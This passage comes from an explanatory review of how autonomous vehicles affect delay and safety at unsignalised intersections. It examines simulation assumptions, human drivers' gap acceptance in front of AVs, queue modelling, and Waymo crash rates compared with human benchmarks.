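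CoEXist dealt with this uncertainty by simulating a range of behaviours and reporting a range of effects. *Technical report on the application of AV-ready modelling tools* (Olstam, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the common practice of choosing one or two behaviours and calculating their exact effect. Reporting a range is more honest, but it is only useful if the behaviour of real AVs falls within the range simulated.

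### A safety margin chosen in advance

LEVITATE, another European project, used the simulation program Aimsun. *Behavioural Parameters for Connected and Automated Vehicles within the LEVITATE Project* (Chaudhry, Sha and colleagues, 2021) explains how the program's cars give way at junctions. The program estimates when the waiting car would clear the point where the paths cross, adds a safety margin, and lets the car go if the next priority vehicle will arrive later than that. After a long wait, it also shortens the gap that a driver requires, which matches the impatience that field researchers have observed in people.

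The project assumed two generations of AV, the first with a safety margin up to 25% larger than a human driver's and the second with one up to 25% smaller. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real-world data on how fully automated cars behave, and relied on earlier research, driver-assistance systems and discussions with experts.

The capacity formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of these margins. In the example of a car going straight across a major road, a human driver has about 2.4 seconds to spare. Increasing that margin by 25% for the first generation raises the required gap to 7.1 seconds, while reducing it by 25% for the second lowers the gap to 5.9 seconds. With 600 priority vehicles an hour, capacity falls by 9% for the first generation and rises by 11% for the second. The margin chosen before running the simulation therefore largely determines whether AVs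 will help at that junction.

LEVITATE's scenarios also assume that a cautious generation of AVs arrives first and reaches 40% of passenger cars before any assertive AVs appear, and that the assertive ones eventually replace them. A forecast built on this schedule would tend to show junctions getting worse and then better. That may turn out to be right, but the simulation would not be independent evidence for it.

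Chaudhry and colleagues also reproduce VISSIM settings from the Atkins work for the Department for Transport. These follow a similar pattern, with a minimum time gap of 3 seconds for cars with limited automation, 3.6 seconds for cautious AVs and 2.4 seconds for assertive ones.

### Studies that answer a different question

In *An Analysis of Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Communications for Non-Signalised Intersection Control*, Budan, Hayatleh and colleagues simulated reservation control, in which a central computer assigns each vehicle a time to cross. They reported that replacing the lights at a four-way intersection with this system reduced average delay by more than 96%. Every vehicle in the simulation is connected, including those with human drivers, and every driver obeys the assigned time. The result therefore does not show how AVs would affect delay at ordinary stop signs, where no computer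 assigns crossing times.

The 96% delay figure applies to light traffic, below 1,000 vehicles an hour, where fixed-time traffic lights often hold drivers at an empty junction. Average speed was also 18–25% lower than with the lights, because cars slowed down to arrive at their assigned times. Driving the same road at a lower average speed takes longer, so the delay figure probably leaves out much of the time spent slowing down. The lights began to do better as traffic grew, and in heavy traffic AVs had to make up at least 75% of vehicles before queues were shorter than with lights.

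Budan and colleagues tested four AV driving styles "from cautious to aggressive". The most cautious stays 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead and the most aggressive 0.5, while the simulated human drivers stay 0.9 seconds behind. Because even the "cautious" AV follows more closely than the human drivers do, the experiment can't test whether overly cautious AVs will cause queues.

In *Change in Microscopic Traffic Simulation Practice*, Fang and Tettamanti (2022) used two programs, VISSIM and SUMO, to simulate a junction with traffic lights, modelled on one in Hefei, China. They varied what they call gap acceptance, although they use the term for the distance between stationary cars, which they reduced from 2 metres to 0.5.

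In the heaviest traffic, the change cut average travel time by 18% in VISSIM but increased it by 2% in SUMO. The two programs use different car-following models, which respond differently to the same setting. Although this result has little to do with stop signs, it matters for every study here because a researcher who uses only one program can't tell whether an effect comes from the AVs or from the software.

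### How far the assumed gap decides the result

| Study | Control | Assumed gap or spacing | AV share | Change in delay or traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safarov and colleagues | None | Two-second buffer ahead of each car | 100% | No delay up to about 675 vehicles/h per road; one road blocked above about 880 |
| Georgiou and colleagues | Yield signs | Time to clear all paths, with no extra buffer described | 10% to 50% | Minor-road travel time up from 104 to 322 s in the heaviest traffic |
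| Georgiou and colleagues, with communication | Yield signs | The same, but decided earlier | 10% to 50% | Up from 103 to 269 s |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Give way | Safety margin 75–125% of a human driver's | 0% to 100% | Settings only, no delay results |
| Budan and colleagues | Central reservations | Following time of 0.5–0.8 s | 10% to 90% | Delay at least 96% lower than with lights in light traffic; lights better as traffic grows |
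| Olstam and colleagues | Traffic lights | From "brick wall" distance to very short | 0% to 100% | Flow down with cautious AVs, up with the others |
| Fang and Tettamanti | Traffic lights | 2 m down to 0.5 m between stationary cars | One setting for all cars | Travel time down 18% in VISSIM, up 2% in SUMO |

The rows use different measures, so averaging them would be meaningless. Only the first three come from simulations of intersections without lights or a central controller, and they cover just two studies.

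The assumed spacing largely determines the direction of the CoEXist results and sets the point at which turn-taking breaks down in the Bristol model. Results also depend on spacing in motorway research. Georgiou and colleagues cite work by Ntousakis and colleagues (2015) on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Having more equipped cars improved capacity when their time gap was shorter than human drivers', but could reduce it when the gap was longer than about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Olstam and colleagues cite a literature review by Do and colleagues, who warned that studies using their own assumptions about AVs can reach inconsistent conclusions.

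Two findings follow less directly from the assumed gap. Channel capture emerged among the Bristol cars from regular traffic and a rule of never letting anyone in, without being programmed. The long queues at the yield sign are also hard to explain by the AVs' short gap. Both findings suggest that an AV with a reasonable gap setting could still perform badly around other vehicles, which testing one car at a time would not reveal. They give some support to the view that strict rules cause congestion, though less than the raw delays suggest.

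### Simulated conflicts at priority intersections

Simulations designed to measure safety usually count conflicts, which are moments when two vehicles would collide within a short time, often 1.5 seconds, if neither changed speed or direction. A common tool, the Surrogate Safety Assessment Module, identifies these moments from the recorded path of every vehicle.

*A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports the most favourable results. Its researchers added connected AVs to a VISSIM model in steps of 10%, using an algorithm they had written themselves, and counted conflicts at four kinds of junction:

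| Junction | Change in conflicts with 20% AVs | Change in conflicts with 90% AVs |
|---|---|---|
| Priority intersection | −87% | −100% |
| Roundabout | −62% | −98% |
| Traffic lights | +22% | −48% |
| Diverging diamond interchange | +33% | −81% |

A diverging diamond is a motorway junction where traffic briefly switches to the other side of the road.

The 87% drop in conflicts at priority intersections is surprisingly large. If AVs make up 20% of traffic and are mixed in at random, 36% of encounters between two vehicles involve at least one AV. Removing every conflict in those encounters would cut the total by about 36% if human drivers still came into conflict with one another as often as before. An 87% drop means that conflicts between human drivers must have fallen sharply too. AVs might have this effect by slowing or spacing out the traffic around them. Chance could also produce a large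 percentage change if there were few conflicts to begin with. Either way, the figure doesn't measure the share of conflicts that AVs avoid through their own good driving.

AVs have performed much worse in other simulations. For a doctoral thesis, Neufville (2022) simulated AVs with the CoEXist behaviours on two small road networks around London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. In the residential network, AVs performed well on delay but poorly on conflicts. In the commercial network, conflicts rose fourfold in some scenarios. These networks are not single priority intersections, so the results don't directly contradict the 87% reduction, but they show that simulated AVs do not reliably reduce conflicts.

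### Why a conflict is weak evidence about crashes

Researchers count conflicts because crash records for traffic containing AVs are scarce, as Das, Samandar and colleagues (2023) point out in their review of conflict measures for mixed traffic. Conflict counts can still be useful for comparing two road layouts used by the same kind of driver, but they are much more likely to mislead when used to compare human drivers with AVs.

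Simulated drivers rarely make the mistakes that cause real crashes. In Choi's survey, the most common critical reason for crashes at intersections was a failure to look properly. In a standard model, the simulated driver always has the position of the car ahead, and the simulated human drivers in the CoEXist tests had no reaction time. Such models can't reproduce a driver who rolls into a stopped AV while looking up the major road for a gap. They therefore leave out the human errors that AVs might prevent and the front-to-rear crashes that AVs might cause.

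The threshold also favours some designs by definition. An AV that enters only when it can clear the crossing two seconds before the next car arrives will almost never produce a crossing conflict of under 1.5 seconds, so its low count shows only that the software kept to its buffer. An AV that reacts in a tenth of a second might pass safely through a gap that would be dangerous for a human driver, but the tool would record the same conflict for either.

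Even a perfect count of conflicts would not show how many turn into crashes. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 conflicts for every crash, and AVs would have only 130 conflicts in the same traffic. At the human rate, the expected number of crashes would be 0.13. But if the remaining conflicts mostly involved AVs stopping in ways that confused other people, one in 100 might end in a crash. The expected number would then be 1.3, a 30% increase in crashes despite an 87% fall in conflicts. These rates are invented, but nothing in the simulations rules them out.

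### Models fitted to recorded driving

Researchers can reduce the guesswork by fitting their models to recordings of real AVs. Early work concentrated on car-following. Chaudhry and colleagues describe an experiment by Alhariqi and colleagues (2021), who fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, also used in the Bristol simulation, to recordings of 21 or 22 vehicles, one of them automated, driving round a 260-metre circular track. The model reproduced the traffic accurately, but the track had no junction, so the recordings provide no information about gaps at a stop sign.

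*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses recordings from Waymo's cars on public roads to measure how much room drivers leave when they change lanes in front of another vehicle. The typical gap was about 7.6 metres in front of an AV and 9.6 metres in front of a human driver. The paper points out that VISSIM, SUMO and Aimsun take their gap settings from studies of human drivers alone, and so underestimate how often and how closely people cut in on AVs. It offers its measurements as replacements for those settings. The two-metre difference is modest, about 0.15 seconds at 13 metres per second, and drivers changing lanes may not behave like drivers at a stop sign. But it measures an effect that most simulations leave out, because they assume human drivers behave the same way whether or not the other car is autonomous.

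A model calibrated with real data can still be unrealistic, because different driving behaviour can produce the same traffic totals. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026), a working paper on the limits of automatic calibration, notes that large simulations commonly rely on aggregated data, such as vehicle counts, because these are easier to obtain than records of individual vehicles. With 600 priority vehicles an hour, capacity is about 505 vehicles an hour whether drivers have a critical gap of 6.2 seconds and a follow-up time of 3.3 seconds, or a critical gap of 7.2 seconds and a follow-up time of 2.7 seconds. Roadside counts at that level of traffic could not be used to distinguish the two groups. With 1,200 priority vehicles an hour, the second group's capacity would be almost a fifth lower, so a model that assumed the first group's behaviour could miss a queue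 if real drivers behaved like the second.

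## How human drivers respond to autonomous vehicles at intersections

Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands have run three experiments on whether people treat an AV like any other car. In each, drivers waited on a minor road for a gap in priority traffic. In two of the experiments, they were more willing to pull out in front of a recognisable AV than in front of a human driver. In the third, whether they were more willing depended on how the AVs had been driving.

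### Pulling out in front of a car labelled as autonomous

In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019), Trende, Unni and colleagues put 17 people in a driving simulator. At each intersection, participants stopped at a stop sign and faced a stream of cars travelling at 50 km/h. Only one gap was wide enough to enter, and pulling out into it would still force the next car to brake. That car was an AV at five intersections and had a human driver at five others. The researchers had told participants that the AVs were programmed defensively to avoid collisions, but every car in the simulation drove the same way.

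Participants drove the course once with no time limit and once with a cash reward for finishing in time. When hurrying, they took the gap 89% of the time in front of an AV and 69% of the time in front of a human driver. With no time limit, the figures were 27% and 34%, a difference of six merges out of 85 that could easily be due to chance. Believing that a car would avoid a collision therefore led people to cut in front of it only when they also had a reason to hurry, as many commuters do.

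The result under time pressure is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the evidence is weaker than that p-value would normally indicate, because the test treats 168 decisions as independent when only 17 people made them. The participants were also young (average age 26) and had just heard that the AVs would be careful.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test on a real road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Eighteen men sat in their own cars at the roadside while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. The Prius looked like an ordinary car in some runs and had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side in others. In the "self-driving" runs, its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to keep his hands out of sight. The same professional drove the car the same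 way in every run.

Each participant kept a hand raised while he thought it was safe to pull out. His critical gap was how many seconds away the Prius was when he lowered his hand. Critical gaps were significantly shorter when the Prius looked autonomous. Before the last three runs with the fake AV, the researchers gave half the men a note saying that it drove very safely and could predict what others would do. Their average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The other half read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their average barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds.

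Nobody pulled out, so participants risked nothing by lowering a hand late. They also knew that someone was sitting in the supposed AV, and told the researchers that this reassured them. That reassurance may explain why the negative note had no effect, and it could also have made participants bolder than they would be in front of an empty car.

### How the AVs' driving style changes the response

In a larger experiment at Delft University of Technology, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*, varied both how the AVs drove and how they looked. They recruited 114 drivers, of whom 95 completed the simulator course properly. The participants drove along a motorway and a regional road, then came to three T-intersections with stop signs. Half the surrounding traffic was autonomous, except in one scenario where humans drove all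 the vehicles. The AVs were bright yellow in some scenarios and looked like ordinary cars in others.

"Defensive" AVs stayed 3.5 seconds behind the car ahead. "Aggressive" AVs, which the researchers later called "less defensive", stayed 1.5 seconds behind. The simulated human drivers followed at between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, so the "aggressive" AVs kept as much distance as the most cautious simulated human drivers. The researchers told participants nothing about either style, so participants could learn about them only from the traffic on the way to the intersections. At the intersections, gaps in the major-road traffic varied randomly between 3 and 10 seconds, whichever kind of car came next.

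Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, give the average critical gaps:

| Traffic on the major road | Car at the end of the gap | Critical gap (s) |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven | Human-driven | 6.43 |
| Half recognisable defensive AVs | AV | 6.15 |
| Half recognisable defensive AVs | Human-driven | 6.66 |
| Half recognisable less defensive AVs | AV | 6.86 |
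| Half recognisable less defensive AVs | Human-driven | 6.69 |
| Half unrecognisable defensive AVs | Either, all looking human-driven | 6.53 |
| Half unrecognisable less defensive AVs | Either, all looking human-driven | 6.31 |

Drivers accepted the shortest gaps in front of AVs that they could recognise and had seen driving defensively, and wanted the longest gaps in front of recognisable AVs that had been driving less defensively. When they couldn't tell which cars were autonomous, they instead accepted shorter gaps in the less defensive traffic. The difference between driving styles was statistically clear when drivers could recognise the AVs, but only just significant when they couldn't, with a value of 0.131 against a threshold of 0.130.

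The effect on the minor road's capacity would be modest. Suppose all 600 vehicles an hour on the major road were recognisable AVs, and queued cars on the minor road followed one another 3.3 seconds apart, as in the *Highway Capacity Manual*. The capacity formula gives 486 vehicles an hour with the critical gap for all-human traffic. Capacity would rise 5% to 509 with the gap for defensive AVs and fall 7% to 452 with the gap for less defensive ones.

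### Whether drivers count on the AV to brake

People may go sooner in front of a car they expect to give way, which would fit the main results of all three experiments. Trende and colleagues told their participants that the AVs would avoid collisions. Soni and colleagues found that a reassuring note shortened the gaps further. At Delft, drivers had watched the defensive AVs hang back from other traffic, and may have concluded that the cars would give way to them too. Drivers in the game of chicken reason the same way.

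The Dutch field test provides further evidence for this. Participants also followed and overtook the Prius. After reading the reassuring note, they pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the fake AV on average, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had no information. But they followed it no more closely than the ordinary car, and passed it at a similar distance to the side. Soni and colleagues point out that the AV has to keep a safe distance only when it is behind. Participants therefore left a smaller gap only when the AV, rather than they themselves, would have to correct it.

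In the field test, participants said they trusted the fake AV no more than the ordinary car, yet they accepted shorter gaps in front of it. Participants who trusted the approaching car more had shorter critical gaps, but this correlation was about as strong for the ordinary car as for the fake AV. So general trust in the other vehicle may matter, but it doesn't explain why the sticker and the fake sensor made a difference.

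Expecting AVs to yield also can't easily explain why Delft drivers wanted more room in front of less defensive AVs than in all-human traffic. These AVs followed other cars no more closely than people did and never exceeded the speed limit. The drivers may have been wary of unfamiliar yellow cars. Their critical gaps in front of human-driven cars were also longer when recognisable AVs were around, at about 6.7 seconds compared with 6.43, which suggests that recognisable AVs made them more cautious in general and that only defensive driving by the AVs offset this.

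*Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025), a doctoral thesis that brings this work together, proposes that drivers respond in two ways. Drivers who don't recognise an AV tend to imitate it, as they would any other traffic, so defensive AVs make them more cautious. Drivers who recognise one respond according to how much they trust it. This accounts for the reversal in the Delft results, although the evidence for imitation is the comparison that was only just statistically significant.

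The expectation that AVs will yield is therefore a good explanation for why people exploit some AVs, but it doesn't fully explain how people respond to AVs in general. A direct test would vary how readily the AVs brake and let drivers learn this from experience. These experiments instead varied the cars' appearance, the information about them or their following distance.

If drivers rely on an AV to brake, safety depends partly on a response they have never tested. Trende and colleagues say their participants overestimated the AVs, which drove exactly like the other cars. They warn that such a mistake could cause a crash if an AV's sensors failed.

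### Recordings of AVs on public roads

AV companies have published recordings from their vehicles, which show how people behave outside experiments. *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 5,000 encounters at intersections between an AV and another road user, and about 16,000 that involved no AV, all taken from recordings in six cities. The AVs had visible sensors and a company logo, so people could recognise them.

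Human drivers behaved much the same whether they encountered an AV or another human driver, with no statistically significant differences in their safety and efficiency measures. But encounters involving an AV took significantly longer to clear, which Li and colleagues attribute to the AVs' conservative driving. The difference was largest when an AV turned left across oncoming traffic without a protected signal and let the human driver go first. These results support the pessimists' claim about congestion but not their claim that people exploit AVs.

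*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses about 570 hours of driving recorded by Waymo in six cities and more than 1,000 hours recorded by the ride-hailing company Lyft in Palo Alto, California. The recordings cover many kinds of intersection, including some where one driver clearly has priority, so the researchers picked out all-way stops by looking for stop signs in the digital maps that come with the data. For each encounter, they calculated measures such as the time between one vehicle leaving the point where the paths cross and the other reaching it.

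The AVs kept larger safety margins than human drivers. People behaved more consistently towards AVs than towards one another, which Rahmani and colleagues think could make traffic flow more evenly. They also argue that the AVs' caution can surprise human drivers and create unsafe situations. Waymo's and Lyft's cars behaved noticeably differently, so a result for one company's AVs may not apply to another's.

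Neither study rules out human drivers exploiting AVs. Most of these measures describe how closely two vehicles passed, not whose turn it was. A driver who took a waiting AV's turn at a four-way stop would pass with plenty of room and look safe in the data. The experiments also covered only priority intersections, whereas Rahmani and colleagues studied all-way stops.

The comparison group also has a weakness. An AV recorded every encounter, including those between two human drivers, so those drivers may have seen the AV. Li and colleagues add that position data are more accurate for the AV than for the cars around it, and that the two groups may have been driving in different traffic. They cite Jiao and others (2024), who argue that these problems could explain why people appear to follow AVs more closely than they follow other cars.

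*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) provides the clearest sign that human drivers exploit autonomous vehicles on public roads, but it covers lane changes, so it is only indirect evidence about intersections. A driver changing lanes is already moving at about the speed of the traffic, while one at a stop sign has to accelerate from rest to cross or join it.

The two-metre difference in median gaps mentioned earlier is between 706 lane changes in front of Waymo cars (7.58 metres) and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars (9.57 metres). Speed could explain part of the difference, since the lane changes in front of AVs happened in faster traffic. Among lane changes where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.51 metres for Waymo cars and 9.25 metres for human-driven cars.

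Only 9% of cut-ins in front of the AV left less than 5 metres, compared with 14% in front of human drivers. In 91% of the AV cases, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the AV, so the gap wasn't shrinking and the AV didn't have to brake to avoid a collision. The paper suggests that drivers may deliberately exploit AVs or may simply have learned that AVs brake reliably. It also acknowledges that Waymo's cars leave more space ahead, which may affect the gaps people accept. It isn't possible to tell from the recordings which of these explanations apply.

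### From gap choices to queues

The effect on traffic depends on many drivers making these choices one after another. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, used the Delft results to model a priority T-intersection in the traffic simulator SUMO. The major road carried 600 vehicles an hour, of which 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% were AVs. The minor road carried 200 vehicles an hour, all with human drivers. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic ten times for each combination of AV share, driving style and appearance.

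For each gap, the simulation calculates the probability that the waiting driver will take it:

p = exp(U) / (1 + exp(U))

In traffic with defensive AVs, the log-odds that a waiting driver takes a gap are −4.83 + 0.64 × gap, with the gap in seconds. A driver therefore takes a six-second gap 27% of the time, an eight-second gap 57% and a ten-second gap 83%. The equation for less defensive AVs also includes the waiting driver's style and whether the next car looks autonomous. To measure the effect of behavioural adaptation, the change in how people drive because AVs are around them, the researchers reran the simulation with drivers choosing gaps as they had in all-human traffic.

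The published differences imply these median delays on the minor road:

| AVs on the major road | 0% AVs (s) | 25% (s) | 50% (s) | 75% (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive, with adaptation | 39 | 58 | 103 | 209 |
| Defensive, ignoring adaptation | 39 | 61 | 94 | 191 |
| Less defensive and recognisable, with adaptation | 39 | 93 | 103 | 167 |
| Less defensive and unrecognisable, with adaptation | 39 | 53 | 62 | 92 |
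| Less defensive, ignoring adaptation | 39 | 57 | 69 | 95 |

Delay rose with the share of AVs in every row. When defensive AVs increased from 50% to 75% of major-road traffic, the median delay roughly doubled, adding about 100 seconds. It also doubled when the simulated drivers ignored the AVs, so changes in human behaviour were not the main cause. At a 75% share, defensive AVs added 170 seconds to the all-human delay, and about 150 of those seconds remained when the drivers did not adapt.

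Adaptation mattered much more when AVs were recognisable and less defensive, because drivers were reluctant to pull out in front of them. At a 75% AV share, median delay was 167 seconds with adaptation and 95 seconds without it. The researchers base their statement that ignoring adaptation understates delay by up to 75% on these figures, but the percentage is calculated relative to the 95-second delay.

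Delays on the major road changed by only a second or two. When less defensive AVs were recognisable, fewer drivers pulled out in front of them, so the AVs were delayed slightly less and the human-driven cars around them slightly more.

### How reliable the simulated delays are

The 75% figure depends on an uncertain estimate. The two terms in the equation that separate recognisable AVs from unrecognisable ones are not statistically significant individually (p = 0.35 and 0.47), although they may be significant together. The equation also implies that drivers are more willing to go in front of a human driver than in front of a recognisable AV when the gap is under 6.9 seconds but, oddly, less willing when it is longer, and long gaps are the ones that clear a queue.

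On the other hand, the simulation largely leaves out drivers' exploitation of defensive AVs, which the experiment found. Critical gaps were shortest in front of recognisable defensive AVs, but the statistical model that best fitted the data from defensive traffic used only gap length. Simulated drivers therefore treat a defensive AV and a human-driven car alike. If they took shorter gaps in front of the AVs, as the participants did, the delays in the top row would be somewhat lower.

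The simulated drivers are also hesitant even before any AVs are added. The *Highway Capacity Manual*'s values for a right turn give an average wait of about 12 seconds at these traffic volumes, while the simulated median is 39 seconds. Slowing down and speeding up again account for some of the difference, but the simulated junction is probably closer to capacity than a real one would be. Near capacity, losing a few gaps adds a great deal of delay, as the earlier example showed.

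Impatience would shorten the longest waits. Participants at Delft never had to wait long for a gap, so the equations don't capture how drivers behave after three minutes at a stop sign with a queue behind them. Real drivers accept shorter gaps as delays grow, so few would probably keep refusing gaps for 209 seconds. Some would pull out when they shouldn't, adding a collision risk that this simulation doesn't measure.

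Reddy and colleagues also applied the same gap choices at every AV share, although the experiment tested only 50%. Drivers may choose differently at other shares. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* reports that participants in a simulator followed other cars more closely and moved off faster at traffic lights as the share of AVs increased. If drivers also accepted smaller gaps at stop signs, delays at high AV shares would be lower than the table suggests.

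### Why evenly spaced traffic blocks the minor road

These weaknesses affect the size of the delays more than they affect the main cause, the spacing of major-road traffic. If 600 cars an hour pass exactly six seconds apart, a driver who needs a 6.2-second gap can never enter. If the same 600 cars arrive at random, many gaps are longer than that, and the capacity formula gives 505 vehicles an hour for the minor road.

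Real AVs would fall somewhere in between. Suppose every car stays at least m seconds behind the one in front, and the rest of the interval between them is random. With 600 cars an hour, the share of gaps that last at least t seconds is then exp(−(t − m)/(6 − m)), for any t longer than m. For drivers with a critical gap of 6.2 seconds and a follow-up time of 3.3 seconds, this gives:

| Minimum time between cars (s) | Gaps of 6.2 s or more | Cars entering per usable gap | Minor-road capacity (vehicles/h) |
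|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 2.4 | 505 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 1.9 | 406 |
| 3.5 | 34% | 1.4 | 278 |
| 6 (perfectly even) | 0% | – | 0 |

Human drivers who follow one another closely travel in compact groups, and the very long gaps between groups let several queued cars through at once. AVs that stay 3.5 seconds behind the car ahead stretch these groups out and fill the long gaps, which reduces capacity. The share of usable gaps hardly changes until the traffic is almost perfectly evenly spaced.

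An AV on the major road has priority, so it can cause this delay without making any decision about gaps, even when it is driving lawfully, smoothly and at a safe distance. The debate about AVs at intersections has mostly concerned how long they wait at the stop line, but shortening that wait wouldn't help a human driver who can't pull out because AVs keep passing. Uniform spacing also caused the channel capture in Safarov and colleagues' simulation, and may explain part of the delay at yield signs that Georgiou and colleagues found.

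The effect on real roads depends on the following distances AVs keep. Reddy and colleagues took the 3.5-second gap from the adaptive cruise control settings of cars on sale. That is long for a city street, nearly 50 metres at 50 km/h. The 1.5-second setting is more plausible, but it also increased delay, from 39 seconds to 95 at a 75% AV share, even without adaptation. When traffic is below capacity, grouping a fleet's cars differently could avoid much of the problem.

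Reddy and colleagues suggest that AVs adjust their spacing as they approach an intersection, perhaps after receiving a message that the queue on the minor road has grown too long. For example, four AVs passing six seconds apart take up 24 seconds and let no cars in from the minor road. If they closed up to two seconds apart, they would leave an 18-second gap behind them, long enough for four cars to enter. At 13 metres per second, 4.4-metre cars would then have about 21.6 metres between them, just over the minimum of about 21 metres in the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example with a half-second response time. The AVs could therefore keep a strict safe distance and still let the queue clear, provided that they responded quickly enough and no human driver moved into the gaps between them.

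## What crash records show about collisions at intersections

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, according to Waymo, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while average human drivers would have had 404. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 for Waymo's cars and an expected 169 for human drivers.

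Waymo puts each crash in only one group. Its intersection group covers crashes between vehicles whose paths cross, the kind optimists expect AVs to prevent. If a driver runs into the back of a car waiting at a stop line, the crash goes in the front-to-rear group instead. Pessimists expect hesitant AVs to cause crashes of this kind. Because these records cover real collisions, they are much better evidence about safety than simulated conflicts.

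### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Companies that operate AVs in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, which dates from 2021. Waymo takes its own crash counts from those reports, but has to estimate the figures for human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, did this for 56.7 million driverless miles, and Waymo still uses their method:

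1. Count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways, and divide by the miles that such vehicles drove there.
2. Give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.
3. Increase the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that, by NHTSA's estimate, never reach the police.
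4. Multiply the resulting rate by Waymo's mileage.

The first step counts vehicles instead of crashes so that the rates for AVs and human drivers are comparable. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A crash involving an AV usually involves only one AV, so comparing the AV crash rate with the rate of one in 200 miles would make AVs look twice as dangerous as they are.

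The third step adds 47% to the human figures. Without it, the expected numbers would be about 275 intersection crashes and 115 front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's 15 intersection crashes would still be about 95% fewer than expected, but its 88 front-to-rear crashes would be only 23% fewer. Waymo applies the same national percentage, 32%, to every city and every kind of crash. Drivers probably report a smaller share of minor bumps than of violent side impacts, so 32% is probably too low for front-to-rear crashes.

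Crashes that set off an airbag provide a check, because Waymo does not adjust for unreported ones. Its cars had 12 of these crashes at intersections, 95% fewer than the expected 241, and 34 front-to-rear, 41% fewer than the expected 57. The overall reduction in airbag crashes was 83% after 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, and was still 82% after 271 million miles.

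### Why San Francisco gives such different results

The most thorough outside check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. The researchers read the descriptions and excluded incidents on private property, those where a person was driving, and minor events such as running over small debris.

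For the remaining 736, they ignored damage to expensive sensors and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. This makes the AV and human records comparable by removing minor crashes from the AV record, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human record.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, although Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there.

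The two figures differ partly because they cover different crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 76% lower in San Francisco, based on just five Waymo crashes. The 35% figure, based on 25 crashes, is also uncertain. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 4% and 58%.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from the human benchmark. The table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The last column shows the IIHS rate raised by Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes.

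| City | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate with unreported crashes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks almost match once both include unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used. They compared Waymo's cars, which at the time drove mostly within the city, with drivers across an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use. This weighting is fairer in principle, but 3.6 is a large factor to depend on one adjustment, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers.

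*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) draws a third estimate from Uber's reports to a California regulator, which cover 139 million miles of trips within San Francisco in 2020. Uber's drivers had 518 crashes in which somebody alleged an injury, or 3.7 per million miles, which is between the other two benchmarks. Waymo's current rate in the area, 0.67, is 82% lower. The comparison is rough because 2020 was a pandemic year and Uber's drivers may not have told the company about every crash.

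Waymo's overall result holds under any of these choices. Replacing its San Francisco benchmark with the 1.87 in the table lowers the expected number of injury crashes from 1,024 to about 625, but Waymo's actual total of about 183 is still 71% lower.

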